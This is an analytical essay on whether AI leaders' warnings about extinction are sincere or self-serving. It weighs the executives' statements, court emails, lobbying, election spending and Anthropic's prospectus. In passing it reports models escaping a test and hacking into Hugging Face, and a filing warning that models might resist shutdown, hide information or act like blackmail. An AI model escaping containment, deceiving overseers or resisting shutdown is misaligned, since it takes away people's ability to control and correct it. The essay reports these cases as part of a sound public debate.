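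Blix and Glimmer give the example of the US State Department, which has used AI to search social media for reasons to cancel visas. The software flags the wrong people, but they argue that these errors suit a government that wants more deportations and fewer critics, because anyone might be next. They also argue that AI can push down workers' pay without matching the quality of their work, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market without lasting very long. An employer only needs to be able to say that a worker is replaceable.

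This objection improves on the sales-pitch theory because it takes the audience into account. Amodei's forecast of job losses may sound like an advertisement to an employer and like a threat to a young employee, whatever Amodei believes. The objection works less well for warnings of extinction. A faulty surveillance tool can still serve its owner, but human extinction would serve nobody, and the most important thing to know about such a warning is whether it is exaggerated.

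### What a sacrifice can show

Honest and dishonest people may give the same warning, so the warning is weak evidence of honesty. A sacrifice is stronger evidence, but only if sincere people are much more likely to make it, because insincere people will also give up a lot when they expect a larger return.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 of 200 speakers are sincere, so a speaker chosen at random has a 50 percent chance of being sincere.

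| What the speaker does | Sincere speakers who do it | Insincere speakers who do it | Chance that such a speaker is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 80 | 70 | 80 out of 150, or 53% |
| Makes a costly sacrifice | 30 | 5 | 30 out of 35, or 86% |
| Makes no such sacrifice | 70 | 95 | 70 out of 165, or 42% |

The warning barely raises the odds that a speaker is sincere, because nearly as many insincere speakers give one. Most sincere speakers never make the sacrifice, so although making it is strong evidence of sincerity, not making it lowers the chance of sincerity only to 42 percent. David Sacks relies on the weaker evidence of a missing sacrifice when he infers bad faith from Amodei's decision to keep running Anthropic.

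In real cases, it is harder to tell how much someone has sacrificed. Besides Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares, Alexander names Coxon, who probably gave up Anthropic shares worth millions of dollars. But Big Technology notes that speaking out against AI companies can also lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. If such rewards led 15 of the 100 insincere speakers to make the sacrifice instead of 5, the chance that a speaker who made it was sincere would fall from 86 to 67 percent. In any case, a resignation is mainly evidence about the person who resigned. To judge the sincerity of executives who stayed, we need to know what they or their companies have given up.

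### Judging a claim by its origin

The 86 percent in the example is the chance that the speaker believes the warning, not the chance that it is true. In 2011 the American radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that Judgment Day would come on 21 May, and a retired New York transit worker who believed him spent his life savings on advertisements to warn people. Hardly anyone could doubt that the transit worker was sincere. Big Technology makes the same distinction about AI company staff who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more, saying that they believe it but the number is guesswork.

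The opposite mistake is to reject a claim because of where it came from, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis illustrated one form of it with an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply that he says so only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody again, but his father was right about the triangle. Lewis's point was that we have to show that people are wrong before we explain why they made the mistake. Anyone who answers a claim with "you say that because you sell AI" or "you say that because you own shares in Nvidia" skips this step.

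Even when we have only the speaker's word, distrust removes a reason to believe the claim without giving us a reason to believe the opposite. Someone who ignores everything Amodei says about extinction should believe whatever the other evidence suggests, which may or may not be reassuring.

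## What Musk, Gates and the company founders said, and what they stood to gain

If AI leaders use fear as advertising, they should sound most alarmed when they have the most to sell. Musk, Gates, Altman and Amodei have each spoken or written about the dangers of AI for a decade or more. Their interests in the technology changed greatly in that time, so comparing their statements with what they stood to gain at each date is a rough test of their sincerity. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has also made public some of the founders' private communications with one another.

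### Elon Musk

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and that by developing it we were "summoning the demon".

By then he had invested in two AI companies, Vicarious and DeepMind, the second of which Google bought in January 2014. He told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology and was not looking for a return. Even if that was untrue, neither company had a product that a frightening speech could help sell. Two weeks before the talk, Tesla had unveiled Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Musk was about to sell cars that partly steer themselves, so he had little commercial reason to compare AI to a demon.

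Mark Zuckerberg apparently thought the warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want politicians to think companies like Facebook would do harm with their sudden push into AI. If Metz is right, at least one large company was trying to calm fears of AI at a time when cynics say the industry was inventing them.

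In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety, and he put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years as a non-profit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He received no shares for either gift. But together they equaled only about 0.4 percent of his fortune, which Forbes put at $12 billion in 2015, so they are weaker evidence of his sincerity than they first appear.

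Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. He told the jury in his lawsuit that Page had called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In other accounts of the quarrel, Page accepted that machines might one day replace people and saw this as the next step in evolution. If those accounts are accurate, Page believed in the possibility but didn't think it was worth frightening anyone about, which is nearly the opposite of what the manufactured-fear claim describes.

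The 2023 pause letter is the most suspicious item in Musk's record, because he signed it while setting up a competitor to OpenAI. He incorporated xAI on 9 March, according to Nevada's business records, thirteen days before the letter came out. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report of the trial, mistakenly puts the letter shortly before the incorporation. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed that he was setting up a competitor. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" signed by hundreds of other people.

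That is a strange way to describe a document about the fate of civilization, even under hostile questioning. The pause also would not have held back xAI. It applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no model to rival GPT-4 until 2024, so its engineers could have spent the six months catching up. Musk's commercial interest might explain why he signed, but not why he had been saying similar things since 2014.

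Musk kept warning about AI after he founded xAI. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 percent, but said he thought a good outcome was more likely. That August he said California should probably pass SB-1047, an AI safety bill that would have applied to xAI as well as its competitors.

By July 2026 SpaceX owned xAI, and Musk had taken SpaceX public. MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* reported that he told The Economist people should "enjoy the ride". With rivals like OpenAI and Anthropic pressing ahead, he said, one could be sad about it or "join the club". Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported that he saw no point in trying to slow AI down. He did not withdraw his estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Népszava's *Elon Musk* reported him saying that even if a stop button existed, we probably shouldn't press it.

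Musk changed his mind again less than eight weeks later. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development, and an hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk signed the 2023 letter, so his support for Amodei looks more like a return to an old position.

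New evidence may have influenced Musk. The day after he recorded the Economist interview, OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. A slowdown also suits a company that is behind, and Musk's trailed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Musk's view of the danger has barely changed in twelve years, but his remedy has changed with his position. He wanted a non-profit when Google led the field and a pause when OpenAI did, and he recommended enjoying the ride once he had shares in an AI company to offer the public. It would be surprising for an invented fear to stay so steady. Self-interest seems to have influenced his remedies for AI much more than his belief that it is dangerous.

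### Bill Gates

Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, so for most of the period in which people have accused him of spreading fear he has had no formal role there. He has not been consistent enough to run a campaign:

| Date | What Gates said or signed | His position at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | He was "concerned about super intelligence" and agreed with Musk | Director and technology adviser; he had owned about 4 percent of the shares the previous spring |
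| March 2023 | The possibility of AI running out of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier | No formal role; he owned about 1.3 percent when he last had to disclose it, in 2019 |
| May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction | The same |
| July 2023 | The risks were real but manageable | The same |
| January 2026 | Terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon were a greater risk than a natural pandemic | No formal role; his personal holding is not public |
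| August 2026 | Dealing with the risks should be "the world's top priority" | The same |

The 2015 remark came in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Gates expected machines to do many jobs for us first, which he thought would be good if we managed it well, and to become dangerous a few decades later. In the same session he promoted a digital assistant he said he was working on with Microsoft, but he did so by describing how useful it would be.

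Gates's stake in AI was greatest in 2023. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the trust that funds the Gates Foundation held about 39 million Microsoft shares, though any profit would go to charity. Gates had also seen OpenAI's breakthroughs early, in private demonstrations. His March essay, *The Age of AI Has Begun*, was mostly about what the technology could do for health and education. In April he told Reuters that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. He signed the extinction statement at the end of May, and six weeks later published *The Risks of AI Are Real but Manageable*, which dealt mainly with deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, bias and cheating at school.

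Someone can think, without contradiction, that a danger deserves priority and that we can manage it, as Gates has long thought about pandemics. But someone who signed the statement to frighten people on Microsoft's behalf would be unlikely to have spent July reassuring them. The record up to 2025 is mixed but mostly optimistic.

Gates's tone has grown much darker since. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he warned that a non-government group might use open-source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon. He still called himself optimistic, with what GeekWire described as "footnotes" of caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reported that in August he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words proposing new taxes and bans. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) summarized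 the essay's three main worries as vanishing jobs, criminals and terrorists, and harm to children's development. The essay described loss of control as a longer-term problem.

By October Gates was describing that problem as closer. He told the Royal Society in London that AI might slip out of control within three or four years, before the next football World Cup, according to Vesti.bg's *Бил Гейтс с мрачно предупреждение*. Business Today's *'AI could unleash 20 years of disruption'* reported that in an interview that month he called AI "by far the most dangerous technology ever invented" but also predicted that it would greatly speed up medical research. In September he had told NBC News that AI was powerful enough to cause a billion deaths but that wiping out all of humanity would be very hard, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Bill Gates*.

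Gates could still gain from some of what he says. His complaint that users can remove the safeguards from open models would help companies that keep their models closed, as Microsoft's partner OpenAI mostly does. His foundation works with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent'*. But he also wants mandatory oversight of advanced systems, a tax on the use of AI and some jobs reserved for humans. These measures would reduce the same companies' sales, so it seems unlikely that Microsoft is paying him to propose them.

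### Sam Altman

In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and OpenAI was founded almost ten months later. That June, while planning OpenAI, he joked in public that AI would probably destroy the world but would produce some "great companies" first.

Altman was still giving such warnings in January 2023, when he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and he signed the extinction statement that May. His tone had changed by November 2023, when he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His essay *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to jobs. About a week later, OpenAI closed a funding round that valued it at $157 billion.

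Late in 2024, an interviewer on Fox News asked Altman what would happen if AI decided to take over. He answered that society already knew how to live with things far more capable than any one person, such as institutions. *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) called for solving the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want, but presented this as one task on the way to a very good future.

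Altman stopped stressing the dangers of AI just as OpenAI's products began to sell. This doesn't fit the simple version of the sales-pitch argument, in which the warnings get louder as the company gets richer. People who think he was never sincere can better explain the timing by arguing that fear was useful at first, for attracting donors and idealistic researchers, and became a nuisance when it might bring regulation. The dates are also consistent with Altman having been sincere in 2015 and changing later, either because he learned that ChatGPT mostly follows instructions or because success made the danger unwelcome to think about.

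Altman changed his position again in 2026. In the spring he was predicting that people would one day pay for AI as they do for a utility, according to Axios, and mocking Anthropic for its caution over Mythos. In late July, after the Hugging Face incident, he said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to give society a chance to catch up, as Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported. On 12 September he endorsed Amodei's essay. Berkowitz reports that Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

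Someone talking up danger to attract investors would not normally put off a share sale. But Berkowitz points out that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, and a company may delay a sale for several reasons.

What Altman personally stood to gain is unclear. He told Musk in an October 2022 message that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. If that was true, a higher company valuation would not have made him directly richer, although it would have added to his influence.

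### Dario Amodei

Amodei's first well-known work on the subject was deliberately undramatic. In 2016, as a researcher at Google, he was one of the main writers of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its running example was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that is the quickest way across the room. He and his colleagues wrote that one could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which often led to imprecise speculation. Amodei had no company of his own at the time, so he had little to gain from sounding either dramatic or restrained.

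He joined OpenAI that year and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. His public warnings became more alarming once he had a company. In July 2023 he told the Senate that AI might help people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and that autumn he estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). A cynic may fairly point out that he avoided extreme scenarios at Google and discussed them freely at Anthropic, though the models had also improved a great deal in between.

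*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay of about 14,000 words by Amodei, described how AI might cure most diseases and lift poor countries out of poverty. He explained that he had said little about such benefits before, partly because an AI company that praises AI can sound like a propagandist. Some critics think the warnings are propaganda too, so he risked being accused of marketing whether he wrote about benefits or dangers. Anthropic was reportedly looking for new investors at the time, and publishing his most optimistic essay then would have been an odd choice if he thought fear was what attracted them.

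His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), returned to the risks but warned against treating them in a quasi-religious way, which he called "doomerism". The following month investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that the risks required "even more prudence". He described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as behaving like a fanatically devoted collective, and worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). He promised to let outside evaluators check Anthropic's safety practices with "employee-like access". At the time, Anthropic was weeks away from an offering that Axios said could value it at $2 trillion.

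The amount at stake makes this the easiest of his statements to suspect. It is also unusually easy to check because he gave a date. If nothing like that swarm is possible by September 2027, he either exaggerated or was mistaken, and the outside evaluators should be able to help judge which.

Amodei argued in the essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This position suits Anthropic because it lets a leading American company support a slowdown without having to fall behind. Someone sincerely afraid of both AI and the Chinese government would make the same argument.

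### Executives who sell AI without the warnings

Few other executives with as much to sell used fear to promote AI in the first years after ChatGPT, which suggests that fear was not a good way to sell it. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Zuckerberg had thought such fears "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jensen Huang told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

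Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign the extinction statement, so the leaders did not divide strictly by company. Their earlier beliefs predict what they said better than their commercial interests do. Most of the leaders who warned had worried about AI before they ran AI companies, while those who came to AI from selling software, advertising or chips were generally reassuring.

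### What the founders told one another

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning the non-profit he had funded into a business without his knowledge. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to undercut it to benefit xAI, as PBS reported. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. By then the two sides had made public many emails and text messages, most from 2015 to 2019.

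In the earliest messages, Altman and Musk treated the danger as real. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he suggested that five people, including Gates, should govern the new laboratory, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

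Musk had nothing obvious to gain by faking distress to a colleague. Altman's messages are weaker evidence because he was asking Musk for help, and Musk, who was rich and famous for fearing AI, wanted to hear concern about safety.

Altman also thought about when to issue a warning. He and Musk had been discussing a public letter in favour of regulation, and in June 2015 Altman advised waiting until the laboratory was under way. He could then release the letter with a message that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off it, and Musk replied "Agree on all". This is the closest the correspondence comes to the scheme that cynics imagine, since a founder was planning to combine a call for regulation with the launch of his own project. But Altman had already argued for regulation on his blog that March, so the plan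 concerned the timing of an opinion he had stated openly.

The clearest gap between public and private statements was about openness. OpenAI's founders were telling interviewers how good it was to share AI research freely. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the others that they should share less as they got closer to building powerful AI, in case someone unscrupulous used it. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". So the public claim they only half believed was a reassuring one, and they were more worried in private than they sounded. Two months later Brockman prepared an answer for Wired which conceded that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

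Musk's conduct also fell short of his principles. In April 2016, replying to a question from The New York Times, he wrote that no one company or person should control AI. But when the founders discussed creating a for-profit company in September 2017, he told them he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman replied that he had shown them absolute control was extremely important to him, and that they did not want to build something that would let him become a dictator. Altman testified that the founders felt no single person should control such a technology, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI has published emails to show that Musk questioned the non-profit structure from the start.

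In the same message, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that hopes of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. They knew both men well and doubted their motives, but never suggested that either was pretending to be afraid of AI.

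Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI safety researcher, described the closest thing to a private dismissal of safety concerns. He testified that at a 2018 meeting, when Musk was leaving OpenAI, he told Musk that racing to build human-level AI was unsafe and "reckless". According to The American Bazaar (2026), he said Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". Musk denied this but acknowledged he might have said "Don't be a jackass", TokenFeed reported. Achiam's colleagues, including Amodei, later gave him a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

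Even on Achiam's account, Musk dismissed only the need for caution in his own project and did not say that AI was harmless. Achiam thought Musk wanted to hurry because he feared that another company would develop the technology first and misuse it. The dismissal still reflects badly on Musk, who has so often asked other people to be careful. The trophy is modest evidence in Amodei's favour, since he was taking the cautious side in a private joke three years before he had a company to promote.

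Other testimony suggested that Musk paid little attention to safety at xAI. He agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI carries that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although his company issues them. Former board members testified that they had removed Altman in 2023 partly over concerns about his honesty and candour. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

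Brockman was at times more confident in private than the public warnings suggested. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In 2023 the company publicly acknowledged that it still had no way to control a superintelligent AI. Brockman made the prediction while trying to keep Musk interested as a donor, so it may reflect the need to raise money more than how worried he was.

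None of the published messages shows Musk or Altman calling the danger imaginary. This is some evidence that they were sincere, because each side's lawyers were trying to make the other side's leader look dishonest, and an email saying that the talk of extinction was just for the press would have helped them. However, people do not write everything down, and the lawyers chose which messages to use for a dispute about a charity.

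The messages also come mostly from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had little to sell. They are much better evidence that the founders' fears were sincere in those years than that Altman or Musk was sincere in 2026. No comparable collection of private papers exists for Gates, or for Amodei since he started Anthropic. An unnamed employee of one leading company told a journalist in about 2023 that they had discussed the risk of extinction in very private settings with "basically everyone relevant", and that the concern was usually genuine. This is only one insider's account, but it is consistent with the emails.

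## Whether AI companies act as if fear helps them

At the end of 2024, most of the companies that earn the most from AI were reassuring people about it. If fear of AI were good for business, they should have been spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, yet Musk was the only serving head of a very large one who had called AI an existential risk outright. Nadella, Bezos, Zuckerberg and Huang had all been reassuring. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, wrote enthusiastically about AI in his April 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction. In 2023, when a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question.

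Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to agreeing with Musk. He told CBS in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The remark appeared in a bonus segment for paying subscribers, so it was poorly placed to work as advertising.

This count leaves out Altman and Amodei, whose companies were much smaller then, and Hassabis, who runs only one part of Google. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and Nvidia sold chips to nearly everybody, so both would have benefited if alarm was drawing money into AI. This weakens the objection a cynic could raise, that fear helps only a company that depends on its most advanced model and does little for one that also sells phones or advertising.

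### The replies to Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development in an essay, and other executives took sides. Altman and Musk agreed with him, and Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Amazon would not back an industry-wide slowdown and said it saw no need to choose between progress and safety, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. It declined even though it owns shares in Anthropic and so stood to gain if Amodei's alarm was good advertising.

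Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after the essay. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Mathur (2026) reports his argument that every laboratory already has reasons to be careful, because customers will not want software agents that ignore their instructions and a company is liable if its systems cause harm. He wrote that Meta had held back its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait. He also expected trust and alignment (making AI do what its users intend) to become what sets models apart. Zuckerberg was also promoting safety as a selling point, but without appealing to fear.

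Huang told CBS News that there was no chance of the world ending in 2030 and that people who stir up such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects ‘AI will end the world’ claim* reports that he then suggested politics or a wish for attention, but admitted that he did not know the reason. He had inferred a bad motive because the claim made no sense to him. He was more specific about the companies that want to slow down, saying they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", meaning liability for harm their products cause.

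Huang complained in January that the backlash against AI was "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers", according to Harrison Dupré, in *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. His annoyance is evidence against the claim that fear helps AI companies. If talk of doom persuaded customers that AI was immensely powerful and worth buying, Nvidia would sell more chips without Huang having to frighten anyone himself, but he seems to think that such talk loses him business.

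### Which laws the companies supported

California's SB-1047 gave the companies their first serious chance to support binding rules on catastrophic risk. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the models down. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

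OpenAI's opposition to SB-1047 is hard to reconcile with the theory that it wanted rules to keep out competitors. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for licences that would spare small developers, and SB-1047 spared them too. It is reasonable to prefer a national law to a Californian one, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI still holds that only the federal government should regulate AI. But by 2025 Altman was no longer asking Congress for licences. Because OpenAI wants only federal rules and does not press for strict ones, it behaves much like a company that wants few rules.

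Anthropic's record is different, though not as good as its reputation. It first asked for changes to SB-1047. After the legislature made some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. Critics have attacked the changes it requested. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a post accusing the company of opposing mandatory safety plans, an independent agency, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of robust oversight.

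If the critics are right, each of those changes would have reduced Anthropic's obligations under the law without adding to a start-up's. That looks like a company trying to limit its own obligations, which is ordinary corporate behaviour and nearly the reverse of regulatory capture. The same post accuses Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act, a later safety law, would hurt small companies. It would be strange for him to raise that objection if Anthropic's plan was to burden small companies.

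Amodei said in June 2026 that Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, or even threaten humanity by misbehaving on its own. But he said it was less clear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. This is a reasonable argument for light rules at an early stage, though it also suited Anthropic, a young company that would have had to obey any rules.

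Anthropic has since taken more political risk. In May 2025 it lobbied members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped the states from regulating AI. The bill was a White House priority, and the lobbying angered officials there while most technology executives were seeking their favour, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic then supported SB-53, a Californian law that requires companies to disclose how they handle safety, as Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic προσπαθεί να φτάσει την OpenAI* notes. The law's main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so it is a poor example of the harm to start-ups that Sacks complained about.

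Anthropic now says the law should require companies to publish their evaluations of catastrophic risk and summaries of their safety tests. It is therefore asking for more laws, although Huang denied that it was. The policy still partly suits the company, since it already publishes such material and would have to change less than a competitor that does not.

| Company | What its leaders say about the danger | SB-1047 in 2024 | Later conduct |
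|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei warns of catastrophe | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Backed SB-53, fought a federal ban on state rules, funds a group that wants stricter rules |
| OpenAI | Altman warned, reassured, then warned again | Opposed | Wants federal rules only; its president funds a group that wants light ones |
| Google | Hassabis warns; Pichai has said little | Opposed | Hassabis's laboratory proposed an industry-wide standards body |
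| Meta | Zuckerberg plays it down | Opposed | Announced $65 million for state-level politics |

Warning of catastrophe therefore does not predict support for binding rules very well. Of the three frontier companies whose leaders warn, two opposed the first serious attempt at such rules and the third hesitated. People who think the companies talk about distant dangers to avoid regulation can point to OpenAI and perhaps Google. Anthropic has supported laws that bind it, and those laws exempt the small rivals that critics say it wants to crush.

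### Election money

People in the AI industry paid for two opposing campaigns in the 2026 American elections, both run mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors, including Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

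The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funds at $125 million. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm holds a large stake in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife are also among the biggest donors, and OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped think up the group. OpenAI says it is independent of the group.

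Public First, the smaller network, wants stronger safeguards. It had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave $1 million and that Anthropic barred the recipients from spending the company's gifts on elections. They could still use the gifts for other political work.

Meta separately gave $20 million to a committee in California and $45 million to another that works in state politics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

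The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second in the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day. Among competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on a Republican in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

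Leading the Future, a network with more than $100 million to spend on winning support for the AI industry, planned to run advertisements about the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. It was copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency business. The people behind the network evidently did not believe that a powerful and frightening technology would appeal to voters.

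The money also weakens the capture theory for OpenAI, because its president and investors paid to prevent strict rules. Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret, because a company would pay for stricter rules if it was frightened or if it hoped to gain from them. Anthropic spent about $40 million, less than a quarter of one percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is too little to tell which motive it had.

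Political campaigning also makes a company's warnings easier to discount, as Leicht points out in *Anthropic Against Itself*. A frontier company that finds a danger in its own unreleased models can be a valuable whistleblower, because it has some reason not to raise false alarms. Once the same company is promoting particular laws and candidates, its opponents can dismiss each warning as part of the campaign, as Sacks has done.

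### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, after seven weeks of headlines about extinction, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering. A prospectus is more useful evidence than a speech because American law lets investors sue if it contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact.

Anthropic's prospectus gave 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Musk's SpaceX had used 38 pages out of more than 250 for risks. Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, according to CBS News'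 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, found that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. But warnings about AI in general have become routine. In 2025, 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one serious risk from AI, up from 12 percent two years earlier, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500*. They cited damage to their reputation most often. Microsoft and Meta had been listing dangers such as biased data, copyright claims and deepfakes since at least 2024. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use the risk sections of their filings to prevent shareholder lawsuits.

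That purpose limits what the prospectus can prove. A shareholder who loses money can sue over a danger the company left out, but will find it much harder to sue over one it exaggerated, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. The warning shows that Anthropic and its lawyers did not think they could safely omit extinction, but not how likely they thought it was.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He concluded that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was playing down the danger "quite a lot". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the filing attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. In his essays, Amodei gives it as his own opinion.

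This difference fits poorly with the sales-pitch argument, which holds that fear attracts investors. Anthropic could have described the danger vividly in the one document it wrote to sell shares, but it used flat language instead. A cynic could still take the difference as a sign that Amodei exaggerates when shareholders can't sue him.

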